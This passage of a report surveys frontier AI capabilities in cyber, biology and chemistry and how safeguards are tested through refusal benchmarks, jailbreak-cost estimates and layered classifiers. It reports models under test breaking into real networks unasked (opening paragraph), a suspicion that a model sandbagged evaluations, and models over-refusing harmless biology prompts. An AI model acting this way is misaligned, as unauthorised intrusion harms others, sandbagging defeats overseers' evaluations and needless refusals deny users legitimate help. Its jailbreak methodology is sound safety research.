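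Incidents during testing are better evidence of what models can do unaided, because no human attacker was involved. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under evaluation had acted inside its own network and that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described an AI system acting on its own to hack another company. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The incidents show that an agent can get into a real system without being asked to, but they are weak evidence of how well it would do against a well-defended one.

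### Repairs

Defenders have used the same capabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The total doesn't separate flaws found by AI from the rest, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

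The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also used frontier models for defence. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. The models' contribution is clearer here than in the Linux figures, but this was one organisation with unusually expert staff, checking a system it knew well.

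### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The main objection to the range results is that nobody was defending the ranges. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, and the older ranges had even fewer defences. The AI Security Institute notes that the older ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a real security team time to notice the intrusion. The NCSC's experience supports this objection, because the AI-driven attacks it has seen are easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier.

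But many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy. The NCSC believes basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, and Zero Energy already followed much of it. An organisation with up-to-date software and a team monitoring its network around the clock can reasonably discount the result, but one with neither should probably take it as a warning.

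Defenders also gain from AI. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single fix can protect every user who installs it. But an attacker can act on a discovery at once, while a defender has to test the fix, avoid breaking anything and install it on every affected machine. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

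Companies can give defenders a head start by restricting a new model to them at first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, but the head start was short. Just over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Axios concluded that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected.

It remains unclear from this evidence whether attackers or defenders will benefit more in the longer term. Large software makers may well gain an advantage because they can scan and repair their products continuously, while small organisations that patch late fall further behind. AISI is adding active defences to its cyber ranges, which should at least show how often the models still succeed when someone is trying to stop them.

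## What models can do in biology and chemistry

Laboratory work usually needs a person, unlike most of a cyberattack, so a model's answers in biology and chemistry matter only if that person can use them. Evaluators therefore distinguish four abilities: recalling knowledge, designing and reading protocols, troubleshooting laboratory work, and helping a person succeed in a laboratory. The best models now beat people with PhDs on written tests of knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting, but there is much less evidence that they help novices succeed in a laboratory.

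### Recalling knowledge

The AI Security Institute's biology and chemistry question sets cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, general knowledge and the output of scientific software. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models scored roughly 23% in 2022, a model first beat the experts in early 2024, and the best score was about 61% by late 2025. Models did less well in chemistry, relative to experts.

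The size of the lead depends on which expert baseline is used. In its summary of the same results, the AI Security Institute says that biology PhD holders average 40–50%, which is above the 38% baseline. Against a baseline of 45%, a model scoring 61% would still be clearly ahead of the experts, but by about 35% instead of 60%.

The independent evaluator SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this OpenAI model from June 2026 outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests, which is harder than beating the experts' average. On one test, which covers niche biology that only a handful of specialists know, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

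Progress since then has been uneven. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newer model scored about 61% on the virology test questions it didn't refuse, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, but its results across all the tests were mixed.

### Designing and reading protocols

Models can write a detailed protocol in seconds, a task that takes an expert several hours, and adapt it to the reader's level of knowledge. The AI Security Institute first saw models produce feasible protocols in late 2024. A skilled person could probably make such a protocol work, but a novice might still fail at any step that requires practice. The institute's trial in which models raised non-experts' odds of success 4.7 times did not test this practical skill, because participants only had to write a protocol.

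Models have done worse at design tasks in which each step depends on the one before. In another of the institute's tests, models had to design a piece of DNA using web search and specialist software. By late 2025, they could find the parts in online databases, even when the instructions didn't name them, but struggled to combine them into a complete design.

Newer models have done well on some other design tasks. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the papers that described them, and the model's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, models designed proteins to attach to chosen target molecules, a property that many medicines depend on. Laboratory tests found evidence of attachment for five targets. This is stronger evidence than a score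 on a written test because the proteins were made and tested, although trained staff did that work.

### Troubleshooting

The AI Security Institute tests models on questions about common laboratory problems. A model first beat experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did. The best models scored a little over 80%, compared with an expert baseline of 44%.

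A beginner may not know which details matter when describing a problem in words, so the institute also gives models photographs with questions a novice might ask, such as about possible contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Until shortly before the report, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could. Models first beat the experts in mid-2025.

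Real laboratory evidence is often messier than the material used to test models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that many existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of a failed experiment. OpenAI's alternative has 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw data. The company says models still fall short in some areas.

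### The GPT-6.2 tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 and placed both at its "High" level for biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical" (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on the tests for the Critical level.

Such flat results could mean that the new models are no better at biology than the previous ones, that the older tests have become too easy to show an improvement, or that the models are underperforming on purpose. Mowshowitz worries about the last of these, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. SecureBio's mixed results on separate tests make a fault in OpenAI's tests less likely, but they don't rule out deliberate underperformance, which could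 affect both sets of tests.

The card also includes exploratory tests of whether a model can do research as well as answer questions about it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but 21 are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. If a model judged 15 of 21 correctly, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points.

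In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent methods for predicting biological properties such as protein stability. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately, so a model can't do well on both by copying a standard method or by proposing an original one that doesn't work.

The most ambitious test came from an outside group, Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the results, without guidance once the run began. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning, so the test is hard to use as a warning.

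OpenAI also gave two leading pandemic scientists a version of the model without refusals. They used short, open-ended prompts to try to get it to propose new biological threats, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or new. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous. The conclusion is reassuring about attackers who start with little knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about a specialist who already has an idea and asks the model detailed questions.

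### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of whether models help people with physical laboratory work. The trial, which assigned people to groups by chance, was the largest public one of its kind.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off.

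Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, using only harmless materials, on five tasks that together stood in for work with a dangerous virus. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and working with DNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

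The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Very few did, and the AI group did no better than the internet group:

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

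The P-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its P-value is below 0.05.

The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. The AI group completed this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among regular attenders, the difference in success rates was also significant. That result deserves less weight because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, so one was more likely to reach significance by chance. Excluding people who attended less can also make the two groups less comparable.

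Completion rates don't measure partial progress, so the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in all. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it. They planned this analysis only after the trial, because so few people had completed the tasks, and the result is therefore suggestive at best.

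#### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were much too high, and with so few successes, the trial had only enough statistical power to reliably detect a very large effect.

If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.4%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5%, the chance would have been 73%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

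The result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless. It does count against the large improvement that the forecasters expected.

#### How the participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but had more trouble with the DNA task, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often.

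Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows better than text how to handle cells and equipment.

### Why both results can be true

A novice may make little progress in a laboratory even with help from a model that has excellent knowledge. The writer of a test question has already identified the problem and described it clearly, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, ask about the right detail, recognise a bad answer and carry out the advice. An expert can often spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may follow the wrong instructions.

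A study can also miss a few small but real improvements. If a novice completes each of three independent tasks 40% of the time without a model and 48% of the time with one, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% (0.40³) to 11.1% (0.48³). In a group of 77, that is about five successes without the model and eight or nine with it. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of this size.

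Some results from the AI Security Institute's internal studies are more worrying. Novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture. The institute has released few details, and its correlation may arise because more motivated people both ask more questions and work more carefully. The randomised comparison is better evidence of what the models contributed.

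People who find the trial reassuring conclude that practical skill is still a major barrier and that test scores exaggerate the danger. They can also point out that more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even though the trial was easier than a real attempt in important ways. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately.

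The trial's null result may not apply to a determined attacker, who might have more than eight weeks, better training or skilled partners. Participants worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. They were also all novices. SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. If models help trained people more than novices, a trial of novices misses part of the risk.

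The strongest reason for caution is the age of the models. The trial began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. By December 2026, all were more than a year old, and several generations of stronger models had followed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case from frontier models.

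The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. It doesn't show what a late-2026 model would do, and neither do higher test scores, because models already scored high in 2025, when the benefit in the laboratory was small or uncertain. A larger trial with current models would be much more informative than another written test.

### Chemistry

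Most of the public evidence on chemistry comes from the AI Security Institute. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did no chemistry tasks, and SecureBio's tests focus on biology. In its chapter on biological and chemical capabilities, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card divides the main tests into those for High and those for Critical "biological capabilities". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", none with chemistry in its title. A joint rating for the two fields therefore seems to rest mostly on biology.

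The most likely reason for this imbalance is that the worst case is more severe in biology, because pathogens can reproduce and chemicals can't. The harm from a chemical therefore depends on how much of it somebody makes and how many people are exposed to it. Causing harm on a larger scale takes more material and equipment, which a model can't supply. Biology is also easier to test because specialist groups such as SecureBio build biology tests for developers to use.

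These are good reasons to spend more on biology, but biology scores can't substitute for chemistry scores. A model that knows how cells behave may still be unable to plan a chemical reaction or diagnose one that failed. The practical barriers also differ. Much of the biology in the trial involved keeping living material healthy, while chemistry depends more on obtaining materials and controlling reactions safely. A null result in a biology laboratory therefore can't show how much a model would help a novice chemist.

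Developers measure chemistry skills that are useful to customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) lists medicinal chemistry, the design of molecules for use as drugs, among the model's improved skills. The addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists it under beneficial capabilities. Such skills are dual-use, so a lack of dedicated hazard tests doesn't mean that chemistry capability has stopped growing.

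It is less clear whether chemistry scores rise more slowly than biology scores. The AI Security Institute found models were further ahead of experts in biology, but described chemistry as "quickly catching up", which suggests the gap was closing by late 2025. Part of the gap also arises because experts score higher in chemistry, which makes an equal gain in marks look smaller.

For troubleshooting, the expert baseline is instead higher in biology (44%) than in chemistry (38%), so an equal gain in marks would make chemistry look like the faster-growing field relative to experts. The institute's published figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't show whether chemistry has caught up since.

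## How safeguards work and how they are tested

Most of the capability scores in the last two sections come from models with some or all of their safeguards switched off, but the public uses these models with the safeguards on. The amount of dangerous help an ordinary user can get therefore depends on several layers of protection, and testing one layer can give a very different result from testing them all together.

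### The layers

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of developers' practices by the AI governance research group GovAI, separates measures that change the model from measures that control how people use it.

Changes to the model start with its training data. A developer can filter out the most dangerous material so that the model never learns it, and a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But hazardous and useful biology often appear in the same papers, so a broad filter would also make the model worse at medicine. Later in training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The model learns this from examples, not a fixed rule, so it may or may not refuse an unfamiliar request.

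Classifiers screen requests and answers. Because they are separate from the model, a developer can tighten or loosen them without retraining it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends two further kinds of monitor. One checks the model's written reasoning, where signs of a harmful answer may appear early. The other checks the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and is often harder to get past than a filter that checks only text.

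Account checks restrict access based on who the user is. A developer might, for example, require proof of identity or switch off some classifiers for customers it trusts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting verified scientists discuss dual-use research that a model would refuse to discuss with anyone else. It also points out that this could fail, because people share logins (or resell them, as in the attacks the NCSC reported) and because proof that someone works at a university doesn't show what they intend.

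Developers monitor use after release to catch worrying activity that the other layers let through. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked all five. The cases don't establish what the scientists intended or how many similar users Anthropic missed. But a check on professional credentials might well have let these scientists through, so there is reason to keep monitoring accounts after approving them. Gounder objects that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law backs up what it did.

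Developers also repair safeguards after release. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds to check that they stayed fixed.

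Several imperfect layers can together provide strong protection if they fail on different requests. Suppose trained refusal, a request classifier and an answer classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.10³). If every layer misses the same requests, 10% get through and the extra layers add nothing. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, and testing each layer separately won't show how many harmful requests get past all of them.

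### What remains after a download

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers misuse of models by people with legitimate access. With an open-weight model, that access includes a full copy of the weights, but most of the safeguard layers stay on the developer's servers.

| Layer | Does it remain when someone downloads the model? |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes, though further training can put the missing knowledge back |
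| Trained refusal | Yes, until someone removes it |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Only if the person running the model installs them |
| Account checks | No |
| Monitoring after release | No |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can add its own classifiers and account checks, but someone who runs the model at home has no reason to add them.

A model can achieve respectable scores with refusal training alone. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures are for Beam as released, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes safeguards on open-weight models as brittle and easy to bypass.

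### Refusing too little and refusing too much

If a refusal test contained only dangerous questions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark avoids this by counting it as an error when a model refuses a prompt it should answer, as well as when it answers one it should refuse. Of its 542 prompts, a model should refuse 398 and answer 144.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts, including 249 on the narrowest and most dangerous topics and 149 on dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The other 144 prompts are harmless and should be answered, but many were written to resemble harmful ones. They include general or widely known facts about subjects such as virology and biosafety, and a model that reacts to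 alarming words will wrongly refuse some of them.

Each model gets every prompt ten times. If the developer's system blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models vote on whether the response contains the substance the user asked for. A response that does counts as an answer, even if it is full of warnings. A vague discussion of a related topic counts as a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

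Over-refusal matters because harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives 10,000 biology questions, ten of them dangerous, and its safeguards stop 95% of the dangerous questions and 2% of the harmless ones. They will stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 200 harmless ones. Nearly everyone refused will be a student, a doctor or a researcher, and the developer will be under pressure to loosen the safeguards.

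### Results for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers in the spring and summer of 2026. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of hazardous prompts (5.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest (96.4%). Newer models generally refused more. Google's Gemini models refused roughly 9–12% in the 2.5 series and 45–54% in the 3 series. Small models often refused less than their larger counterparts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused 41.1%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%.

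Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and five from OpenAI, Moonshot and xAI answered between 95% and 98%. Only Anthropic models scored below 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at refusing hazardous prompts, had the lowest rate, answering only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes clustered near the line between safe and dangerous topics, so it was not refusing biology in general. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering hazardous ones is real but limited, and that clearer definitions of what is dangerous could reduce it.

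Models may refuse harmless requests more often in practical work than when answering single questions. When LatchBio, a biology software company, tested models on research tasks, only Grok 4.6 both refused more than half of the dangerous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones in every software setup.

A high average refusal rate can also hide a gap on one topic. In BioTIER, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that each of the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. For safety, Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme publicly. A model with this gap would provide little protection against an attacker interested in that theme, even if it refused 95% of hazardous prompts overall.

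Marshall and colleagues also checked how much someone could gain by using several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker with access to one very permissive model therefore has little reason to try others, except to get better answers. BioTIER records whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct, and a permissive model may well give poor guidance.

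The benchmark has other limits. It uses single questions in English without jailbreaks, so a model that does well may still be easy to jailbreak. Developers can obtain the prompts and so could train for the test, although SecureBio withholds some prompts to detect this. AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no part in the prompts or the analysis.

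### How refusals change after release

While preparing their paper, Marshall and colleagues retested four models with the same prompts and grading, and three had changed a great deal within weeks.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

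Gemini's rise, from about 46% to 74%, is the easiest to explain. In May, all its refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from a block in Google's system, so Google had apparently added or tightened a classifier. The share of harmless prompts that each of the four models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had therefore made Gemini's safeguards against hazardous prompts much stronger with almost no effect on legitimate users, at least on these prompts.

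SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts. A week later, it answered 56.7%, or about 28 more of the 144, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. The classifiers had evidently been blocking many harmless questions without stopping additional hazardous ones. Opus 5.5 still refused over 40% of the harmless prompts, far more than the worst model had in the summer. In July, SecureBio had described over-refusal as a minority problem, which was still true of most models but not of Opus 5.5.

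Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November. It was already answering about 97% of the harmless prompts, so users with harmless questions had almost nothing to gain from the change. As with Opus 5.5, SecureBio traced the change to blocks in the developer's system rather than the model.

A system card published at launch doesn't record any of this. If a regulator had approved Grok 4.7 in early October partly because of its refusal rate, that figure would have been out of date within a month, even though the product kept the same name.

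### A weak layer behind a strong one

Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested it and found a problem that ordinary users could not have noticed. One of its tests measures whether an agent will help someone evade the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. SecureBio ran this test on several versions of the model with different safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request with all production safeguards on. With OpenAI's biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% in the same condition. The trained refusals had largely stopped working on this task, but the fault didn't show with the classifiers on because they blocked every request first. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio counts this as only a partial improvement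 because the help could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

The model was also good at the task. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Anyone who got past the early version's classifiers, either through a jailbreak or because OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer, would therefore have had access to a capable model that mostly complied.

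SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. By 6 November, OpenAI had given it updated versions. The new version refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

This is a good example of what outside testing can achieve, but it depended on unusual access. A tester with only the public product would have recorded 100% refusals throughout and missed the problem. The repair is harder to judge because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, and a perfect score on that test doesn't show that refusals returned for other dangerous requests.

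### The chance of a break per attempt

BioTIER's prompts are plain questions, but a determined attacker will use jailbreaks. Gray Swan tested jailbreaks on 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological or chemical weapons. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

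chance of at least one break = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, p is 2.9%. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.971^20, or about 56%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. The table applies the same formula to three models that Gray Swan tested in November.

| Model | Biology, one attempt | Biology, 20 attempts | Chemistry, one attempt | Chemistry, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
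| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 44% | 1.4% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 49% | 2.3% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 72% | 5.7% | 69% |

Real attempts are not independent, however. Someone who keeps trying small variations of a failed jailbreak will do worse than the formula predicts, because whatever stopped the first version will probably stop the rest, while someone who learns from each failure may do better. In one set of results that Gray Swan published from public jailbreaking contests, covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, anyone who made 1,200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Some of the others probably gave up after a few tries, but skill must also account for part of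 the difference.

A developer can also block an account after repeated suspicious requests. If each attempt has a 2.9% chance of breaking the safeguards, blocking the account after five attempts lowers the overall chance of a break from 44% to about 14%. The attacker can open another account, so this protection depends on how hard the account checks make it to do so.

A weapons project would need many answers, and breaking the safeguards once yields only one. An attacker who needed ten answers and had to break the safeguards separately for each would need about 345 attempts on average at a 2.9% success rate (10 / 0.029), which would give the developer many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this difficulty because the attacker can reuse it.

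### The cost of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. In July 2026, they ran 1,000 random combinations against each of four leading models, along with 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. The test set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only if it did well.

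They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. The cost estimates in the table come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and from the technical report.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
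| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The dollar figures assume random search, so a skilled attacker with FAR.AI's tools would probably pay less.

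#### What the dollar figures mean

The estimate depends on the price of each query, how common working jailbreaks are, and how much they differ from one another. Variety matters because ten minor variants of one jailbreak are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones.

Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they could only estimate a minimum cost of finding one. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need to test more than 300 combinations on average, and the cost of those tests is the estimated minimum. The true cost could be far higher, or no combination of these techniques might work at all. A larger test with no successes would raise the estimated minimum even if the safeguards stayed the same.

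Because the estimate includes the price of a query, a developer that doubled its prices would double the cost of finding a jailbreak without improving any safeguard. The counts don't depend on prices, so prices can't explain a difference of 63 to zero. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. Another option is to measure testers' time, as the UK institute does. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that for some models this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, although testers broke every system.

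#### Grading errors

Timm and colleagues used an automated grader and checked it against human judgements of 600 responses. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published counts.

The effect is largest in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail to reach the 75% mark. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. The misses can't have been perfectly even, since ten jailbreaks did pass for Grok 4.3, but finding none for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that none exist. Because none passed, FAR.AI's announcement also overstates the result by describing a $58 attack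 on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain.

Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for the two stronger models. The human graders read 200 responses from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second review, they found no real successes that the automated grader had missed.

Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

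#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has also used the test to set a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, and must not reliably give usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks. The standard is deliberately low. It excludes attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet it and still be insecure. Failing is more informative than passing, because other developers already defend their own products against these jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

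### When the measures disagree

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. On 2 July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than GPT-5.5 did (73.5% versus 52.3%). That month, however, FAR.AI reported many universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.5.

Part of the explanation is that FAR.AI's totals cover five domains, while BioTIER covers only biology. Under BioTIER's standard, models should also refuse dual-use research questions from the general public, and OpenAI may have chosen to allow more of them. FAR.AI's requests are more plainly harmful, and nearly every model refuses them until someone uses a jailbreak. GPT-5.5's lower BioTIER score may therefore reflect OpenAI's choice of which requests to refuse, while Gemini's jailbreaks show how easily people could bypass Google's safeguards. A developer can adjust a classifier's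 settings in an afternoon to change which requests are blocked, but making safeguards hard to bypass takes longer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences.

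## Whether safeguards lag behind capabilities

Commentators often say that safeguards lag behind capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a widening gap between the two. Fattahi (2026), in a briefing titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, interprets the report of the same name by Bengio and colleagues as a warning that safeguards are not keeping pace. The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on the same report, called existing safety practices insufficient.

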